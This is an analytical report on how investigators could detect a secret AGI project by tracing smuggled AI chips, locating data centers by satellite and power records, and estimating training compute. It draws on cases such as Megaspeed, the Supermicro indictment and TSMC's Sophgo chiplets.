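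The missing GPUs could have been in storage. MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Nvidia also inspected warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the products. Nvidia would not say whether the numbers matched. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that American officials had found some of Megaspeed's orders still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park.

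Megaspeed also had a legitimate reason to stockpile. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the United States planned to start requiring permits for chips going to Southeast Asia. The Trump administration then scrapped the plan. A company that feared losing access would have bought chips before it had anywhere to put them, so Epoch AI allowed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 GPUs could have gone to China.

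Officials suspected Megaspeed well before the public did. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, after the department's monitoring systems flagged possible chip diversion, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a Megaspeed site with help from the Singapore authorities.

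Megaspeed still received more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips over the next eight months, according to shipping records cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia argues the Commerce Department had given it permission. The US government added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, about two years after the investigation began. It had announced no criminal charges against the company by then, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

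Some of the best physical evidence came from Chinese loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) against a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Huang founded Megaspeed), a Bloomberg report, describes how journalists typed the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte then checked its records and found that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*.

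The serial number is good evidence that restricted hardware reached Shanghai within about a year, but much weaker evidence about Megaspeed's role. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the hardware there.

Reuters found more equipment in a Chinese central-bank registry of loan collateral. The entries cover up to 764 servers and modules, worth $270 million, that belong to companies connected to the founder's family and associates, according to the Western Standard. They don't prove that the servers contained banned chips. One entry lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, which fits the H100 and the H800 equally well, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023.

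On December 1, 2026, Reuters published details of 110 internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025. The records add up to $13.3 billion, but The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The total therefore greatly overstates how much hardware the company bought.

The individual orders are more useful, and they are roughly consistent with the customs data. The four largest orders for H100 and H200 servers total about 6,500 machines, or 52,000 GPUs if each holds the usual eight. According to the customs data, Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs, and more than half were Blackwell chips, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones.

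The records also suggest that Alibaba wanted some of the chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, which are probably the same machines. If so, Alibaba may simply have rented them in Southeast Asia, which American rules largely allowed at the time. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had delivered or who used all of the equipment, so even Megaspeed's own contracts don't account for the missing 50,000 GPUs.

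### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

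The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 allegedly claimed that it would use the servers itself, but sent many of them to China. It appears to be a different company from Megaspeed, which had other suppliers.

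Supermicro's compliance team noticed that something might be wrong as Company-1's orders grew, so it held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Company-1 didn't have enough data-center space for the servers it was buying. They allege that the defendants got the holds lifted, found a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases.

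In August 2025, Supermicro's auditors visited a warehouse where, according to prosecutors, the defendants had set out non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing replicas.

The auditors asked the right question about the right customer, but they checked only for objects that looked like servers. The chip registries that some researchers have proposed could fail in the same way, because a serial number on a case shows only that somebody has the label. An inspector who ran a program on a random sample of machines would be much harder to fool, because a replica can't run it.

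According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the public heard about it, but some people were suspicious earlier. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that by December 2024 Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Epoch AI also notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment. So the date of an indictment is a poor guide to when a government first noticed a scheme.

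The indictment came ten months after the shipments, which left time for a large training run. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e, so $510 million would be about 29,000 if the mix of chips was the same. A single cluster of that size could match the computation used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, in under two months. The servers reportedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them, but they may have gone to several buyers, and nobody has shown that they ended up in one cluster.

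The rush in those weeks had the same cause as Megaspeed's. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Liaw allegedly wrote in January 2025, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" An analyst watching trade data would have seen purchases jump before the new rules, but honest customers had the same reason to buy early.

### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

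Smugglers usually take finished accelerators. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, obtained part of one directly from the factory.

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, but in October 2024 researchers found that TSMC had made a compute chiplet inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. A chiplet is a small piece of silicon packaged with others, and a compute chiplet does the main calculations. By the House committee's count, TSMC had made nearly three million of these for Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

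Huawei's newer accelerator, the 910C, uses two compute chiplets, so the three million chiplets would make at most 1.5 million accelerators. The House committee says people generally regard the 910C as comparable to an H100. Huawei would have lost some chiplets to defects and might not have had enough memory for the rest, but this one customer could have supplied Huawei with more computing capacity than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

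TSMC's order book recorded the chiplets under Sophgo's name. Even a perfect count of the chiplets leaving the factory would have missed the diversion, because a count doesn't identify the real customer. The case also shows that a buyer can hide a large order at the world's best-known chip factory without the factory's cooperation. TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty and cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

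Researchers discovered the diversion by examining a finished Huawei product. TSMC first had to make the chiplets and Huawei had to package them, so the discovery must have come months after the first deliveries, and probably much later. It may have prevented further orders, but Huawei kept the chiplets it had. The committee cites an estimate that China would make only enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 of the 910C accelerators, so Huawei could still be using up its stock of chiplets.

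Taking products apart would be less useful against a secret AGI project. Huawei sells its accelerators, so other people can get one. A project that designed a chip for its own use would never need to sell it, so investigators might not have a chip to take apart.

### Which records worked

The most revealing records were often ones that somebody needed to be accurate for reasons other than detecting diversion. A bank that lends against a server, for example, has to know which server it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. The false leases and end-user declarations in the Supermicro case, by contrast, were meant to satisfy the people checking for diversion.

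Tax records have helped in the same way. Invoices from China's tax authority showed that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, had obtained about 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Sharetronic sold the servers to a subsidiary for $92 million.

Customs records can also be internally inconsistent. In May 2025 an $11 million shipment flew from Malaysia to a company at the Shanghai data center mentioned in the loan filings. The record listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and each item cost $264,108. That is far too much for a storage chassis and about right for a server with H100s or H200s. The mismatch doesn't prove what was in the boxes, but an investigator could search millions of entries for similar mismatches.

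Searches of records like these find only small amounts. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government purchases between July 2025 and January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

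Chinese buyers have little reason to falsify such records, since receiving the chips isn't illegal in China. A Chinese state project could order its suppliers to keep its equipment out of public registries, but governments don't always manage this. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) reports that The New York Times read procurement documents in which China's military sought Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

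Sellers have the best records, but their staff may benefit from a suspicious order. Liaw was Supermicro's head of business development. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the smuggling of 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. According to the Business Times, only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees are on the team that checks compliance with export laws.

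A large order can at least prompt a check. Epoch AI's case list includes a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, big enough to require an inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted by smugglers, so the inspection evidently didn't stop them.

### Discovery usually came too late

American authorities have stopped some chip shipments before they left the country. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The police arrested him that May, about seven months after the exports began. His company had almost no assets but had received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. KEDT's *Houston-area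 man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes a prosecutor who said the authorities had prevented about $100 million more from leaving.

Hsu's operation was less than a tenth the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme. The known cases show that a scheme can become very large before the authorities stop it. The House committee calls current enforcement "largely reactive" because it often begins only after someone has moved or relabelled the hardware. There are too few cases to show that small schemes are easier to catch, and they don't include the schemes that nobody caught.

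Late discovery would be less of a failure in a search for a secret AGI project than it is for export controls, which are supposed to keep the chips out of China. Accelerators can remain useful for several years, and a project might need several generations of models to reach AGI, so investigators who found its chips a year after delivery might still have time to act. If the project needed only one training run of a few months, they would probably be too late.

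The delay might also shrink. Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would start requiring buyers outside the United States to use software that reports where AI servers are. The software could have helped in the Megaspeed case, where investigators had to look for the GPUs in data centers and warehouses. It would not have helped in the Sophgo case, because the chiplets were not Nvidia's.

Smugglers also have to expose themselves in ways that a secret project could avoid, because they need customers. Some advertise. One Chinese dealer told the Financial Times that the market was "like a seafood market", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, and others marketed whole racks on social media. Epoch AI's resale estimate depends on dealers of this kind. A project that bought chips only for itself would not need to advertise, and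 could involve fewer people who might talk.

A secret AGI project might not have to break the law to get its chips. American agencies search for smuggled chips because exporting them without a licence is a crime, and they can seize records, question suppliers and offer suspects plea deals. If a front company bought the same chips in the United States and kept them there, it wouldn't violate export rules. Investigators would need another reason to look at it, so the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling is probably too high for such a project.

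## Matching purchases to buildings and power

Even a buyer that breaks no law needs a building for its accelerators, a large electricity supply, and equipment to cool them, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A front company can put a false name on an invoice, but it doesn't reduce the power the chips need, which is about 120 megawatts (MW) for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

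Identifying the building that receives the chips also helps explain an unusual order. If the chips go to a finished data center with enough power, the buyer is probably running them. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so investigators often have time to look for the site.

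### How analysts find a data center

Epoch AI's researchers usually start by using news stories, company announcements, social media posts and databases to learn roughly where a site is, then look for it in satellite images. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County and noticed a large area of cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because an Amazon data center in Indiana looked similar.

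Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: fan-topped cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. Permits add details that images can't show. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address and the owner.

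Images can also show that permits and company announcements are inaccurate. xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its first site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the United Arab Emirates, the data-center company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete, but a satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. An investigator who relied on the announcement might have matched a chip delivery to a building that couldn't yet hold chips.

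Epoch AI's map covered only 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage of the world's deployed AI computing at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many sites under 100 MW may never have made the news. But as long as about half of the world's AI computing is in buildings that Epoch AI hasn't mapped, a buyer with no known building is not very suspicious.

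Satellite images are much harder to search without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for an analyst to identify without already knowing where they are. A secret project would try to avoid the news stories and announcements that usually start a search, so Epoch AI is probably less likely to find a hidden site than its success with publicised ones suggests.

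### From cooling fans to chips

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI uses the size of each cooling unit and the number and diameter of its fans to work out how much heat the unit can remove, then calculates:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implied almost exactly the same capacity.

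The estimates are not always this accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison slightly favors the model, because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to tune it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

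Misidentifying equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The step from power to chips is harder for a secret project. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Investigators couldn't do this for a secret site because they wouldn't know its owner. A 100 MW building could run about 83,000 H100s, or newer hardware equivalent to about 118,000 H100s at Colossus 2's efficiency. It would have less computing power if its chips were less efficient than H100s.

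Counting fans can't reveal a small project inside a known company's data center. A project with 36,000 H100e could match Grok 3's training run in 100 days, but it would use less than 4% of Stargate Abilene's capacity, which is well within the error of these estimates.

Some buildings have no obvious fans to count. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no fans visible from outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but a secret project might accept less power per building in return for being harder to find.

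Thermal images could help with such buildings and also show whether a finished site is running. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to show useful signs of heat from data centers, though analysts have not yet tested them much for this purpose.

### How small a site can be

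Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
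| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3% of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of big cooling towers beside a small building is a good clue that it houses a data centre. A site with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

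Electricity records get less useful in the same way. A data center uses power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines have similar ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW. A steady load gives investigators a building to check, but doesn't show that the building contains AI chips.

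The 10 MW figure depends heavily on a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). In his notes, Clymer describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

These results support the idea that small sites are hard to find, but they don't establish a limit at 10 MW. The largest site the program missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between that and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the threshold is based on a single analysis. They also say that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect.

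If a similar program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would also have 1,000 false alarms to check.

A project that tried to hide could be considerably harder to detect than an ordinary company. It could generate its own electricity, so no utility had a record, or put its chips in a building that already had a good reason for large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, a range that includes a cluster of 36,000. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, though.

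The limit will also rise when measured in computing capacity, because satellites and utilities detect heat and power, and chips are getting more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the performance of AI chips per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 41,000 in three years without drawing more power or giving off more heat.

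People on the ground can find evidence that satellites can't detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspected sites. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms and asking suppliers of specialised data-center equipment who has bought from them. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of underground cooling equipment, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

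### Splitting a project across many sites

A project could avoid building one conspicuous data center by spreading its chips over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s. Each site would fall in the gap in Clymer's sample, so nobody knows whether his program would find it.

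Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that governments should mainly track chips but also monitor data centers. They believe a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. Searching buildings is also inefficient, because AI accounted for less than 20% of data-center electricity when they wrote, and some of the buildings contain sensitive government computers that no country wants foreigners to inspect. A chip registry would avoid many of these problems.

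Other researchers think the danger of splitting training across sites is exaggerated. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing governance, argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, however many sites they use. A government could watch what those companies buy, and cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing power. The sites would also need so much fibre-optic cable between them that the construction would be easy to notice, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

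These two positions disagree less than they seem to, since both depend on knowing who has the chips. Heim and Pilz mainly consider companies whose purchases a government can follow. Scher and Thiergart consider a hostile state that has already obtained chips in secret, and a list of a dozen known companies wouldn't help much in finding it. Splitting a project does little to hide its purchases but could make a search for its buildings much less effective.

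The argument about cables is less convincing. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes what would be needed to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 American sites. Each site would keep a copy of the model and process part of every batch of training data. The sites would then exchange their results and update their copies before starting the next batch.

In Epoch AI's scenario, each batch takes about 5 seconds to process and each exchange between sites takes 0.22 seconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at one site. Distance causes little of the delay, because a signal crosses the 4,800 km of fibre in 24 milliseconds. The bigger problem is the amount of data each link has to carry, which is 6 petabits a second, or 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1%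 of the cost of building the data centers.

A secret project with 20 small sites would train a much smaller model and need far less capacity. Digging trenches for new cable might still attract attention, but a government could use fibre it already had in the ground.

The project could also reduce traffic between its sites by using DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method in which each site trains on its own for many steps before the sites combine their results. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's developers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of 500.

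The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, so a project would need 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If the same relationship held for 20 sites, a project would need about 1.8 times as much, and 100,000 H100s would do the work of about 56,000 in one place. A state might accept that loss to keep the project secret, but it would have to buy many more chips, which would make its purchases easier to notice.

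Research published in 2026 has made distant training look more practical without removing this drawback. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind system for training language models across distant data centers. The system uses less bandwidth, copes better with hardware failures, and doesn't need all the chips to stay closely synchronized. In July, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cited evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training for the same amount of computing, but still treated the loss of quality when sites combine their results as its main limitation.

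Companies have also trained models across separate sites. Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart, as Epoch AI notes. Most companies still prefer large campuses, because one site is simpler to run and has fewer connections that can fail. That preference is weak evidence of what a secret project would do, since it would have a strong reason to accept the inconvenience of several sites.

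Training over the public internet is far less advanced. By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. The computing they used had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models, but Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. These projects rely on volunteers and small companies with ordinary connections, so they are a poor guide to what a government could do with its own buildings and cables.

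Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones, should be easier to split across sites. Most of the chips can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to exchange data as often. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 separate machines this way to train a 32-billion-parameter model. As developers spend more of their computing on reinforcement learning, several small sites become a better substitute for a large one.

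Splitting a project across many sites also makes leaks more likely. Twenty sites need more builders, technicians and guards than one, and any of them might talk. If each site independently had a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 64%. Whoever found it might see only a small data center and not realise that there were 19 more, but a worker who knew about the whole project could reveal all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblower programs and checks on who has held each chip to work even when a project uses small clusters.

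### The complex near Beijing

A very large building can be almost as hard to interpret as a small one. The Financial Times obtained satellite images of a 1,500-acre construction site southwest of Beijing, where work seems to have begun in mid-2024. American officials believe the site will include wartime bunkers for China's leaders, according to Taiwan News. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, saw signs of several underground facilities connected by passages but said assessing them would require more information.

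Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the site could hide an enormous AI data center. The article appeared in the China-Russia Report, a newsletter he edits. The complex has plenty of room, its military purpose would explain tight security, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

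After a review that the article describes as preliminary and non-specialist, Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. Webster adds that the Chinese government would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but it means that finding nothing can't count against the theory. The features Webster does point to would be equally normal at a command center.

The complex in Beijing may not be military. Some experts doubt that the ground is suitable for bunkers, and Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, suggests it could be an administrative complex or a large training center, according to UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing*.

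The case for one huge campus is weaker than Webster suggests. Webster argues that separate sites would lose too much time communicating, but Epoch AI calculates that the delay would be no more than 5% with good fibre. China might hide an AGI project better by spreading it across ordinary-looking buildings than by putting it somewhere foreign intelligence agencies already watch.

The heat from a really large data center would also be hard to hide in the lake. One gigawatt of heat would warm a lake one square kilometre in area and five metres deep by about 4°C a day if no heat escaped. Some would escape, but the warm water should still be visible in thermal images. The heat from a small data center would be much easier to hide, but a small data center would not need 1,500 acres.

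Investigators could look for high-voltage lines, a substation far larger than offices and bunkers need, rows of generators, and cooling equipment or warm water discharge. A command center would have some of these too, so the amount of power would matter more than the presence of this equipment. A gigawatt-sized substation would not show what the electricity was for, but it would give investigators good reason to ask where several hundred thousand accelerators had gone.

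## What chip counts say about capability

Investigators who find a project's chips still have to work out what the project could do with them. They usually start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because they can compare it with estimates for models already tested. The calculation is easy, but outsiders have to guess most of its inputs.

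### From chips to training compute

The formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × share used for training

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The last term is the share of the chips that work on this run rather than on experiments, other models or customers' requests.

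Suppose a project owns 100,000 H100s. Each can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format that developers commonly use for training. If all of them spend 90 days (7.78 million seconds) on one run at 40% utilisation, the total is:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) × 1 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about three quarters of what training Grok 3 took. At the same utilisation, matching Grok 3 in 100 days would take about 117,000 H100s. Berg and Ho's conversion implies only 36,000, but each chip would then have to sustain about 1,290 trillion operations a second, more than an H100's 16-bit peak. H100s run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 36,000 might be enough for an exceptionally efficient 8-bit run. A project that trained in the usual way would need over 100,000, making it considerably easier to find.

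An outsider who knows only that somebody bought 100,000 H100s has to allow for a wide range in the other terms:

| Assumption | Low | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips used for the run | 10% | 60% | 6-fold |
| Utilisation | 20% | 50% | 2.5-fold |
| Duration | 30 days | 180 days | 6-fold |
| *Training compute* | *5 × 10²⁴ FLOP* | *4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP* | *90-fold* |

The low figure is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, and the high figure is slightly more than it took to train Grok 3. A 10% error in the number of chips matters little next to the gap between the two figures.

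A training share of 10% is plausible. AI developers use most of the computing they pay for on experiments, and Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with little computing to spare, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Measuring a site's electricity use would not reveal the share either, because a data center uses about as much power training one model for six months as training six models for a month each.

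### Why equal compute gives unequal models

Two developers can use the same amount of training compute and get very different models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, performed as well or better after 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put Llama far ahead.

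Training compute can be a misleading measure of capability even within one company. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it started from a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training.

A model's capability also depends on its harness, the software that manages how it works through a task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI 3 reasoning benchmark. Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the foundation's standard one, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The model was the same in both tests, so nobody could have predicted the difference from an estimate of its training compute.

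Good researchers can greatly reduce the computing a project needs, but a secret project might struggle to hire them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI's adjustment for the cost of living. A secret project would also have to ask its staff to stop publishing, though it could still read what everyone else publishes.

Chip counts still matter. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that efficiency can make up for having a tenth as much. A chip count therefore gives some indication of whether a project could keep up with the leading developers, though it's a poor guide to which of two projects with similar hardware has the better model.

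### How quickly the requirement falls

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data seems to account for much of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

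Other estimates vary just as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 5-fold progress a year using Meta's first LLaMA models and 4-fold using LLaMA 2, and the 95% interval for the second figure runs from no progress to 10-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the high end. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached, which is the relevant rate for a secret project following the leaders.

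Suppose a training run needs 100,000 H100s today. Epoch AI's range implies that a project could match it later with far fewer:

| Annual improvement | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 50-fold | 2,000 | 40 |

It's hard to believe that 40 chips could do it, and there are good reasons not to apply these rates mechanically. Epoch AI points out that the estimates rely on a few models whose training compute is often a guess, and that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally useful elsewhere.

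Many of the gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so a developer with more computing power benefited more from the same idea. The study extrapolates from these tiny experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the pattern holds, a small secret project would gain less from published research than a large company would, and the requirement would fall more slowly for it than the table suggests.

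If investigators set a threshold in 2026, such as 100,000 H100e per cluster, they would have to lower it at least fourfold by 2028 to catch a project with the same abilities, even at the slow end of the range.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, made the best-known odd chip purchase that turned out to matter. The fund started using AI to trade shares soon after Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in 2015. Its first large cluster had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent about 1 billion yuan on a second cluster with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the best AI accelerators on sale. The purchase was legal because the American export restrictions came later.

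Only four other companies in China had that many chips in mid-2022, all of them large technology companies, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. High-Flyer was an established firm in another business, with a complete training cluster and no cloud customers to explain it. An investigator looking for unusual buyers should have put High-Flyer near the top of the list.

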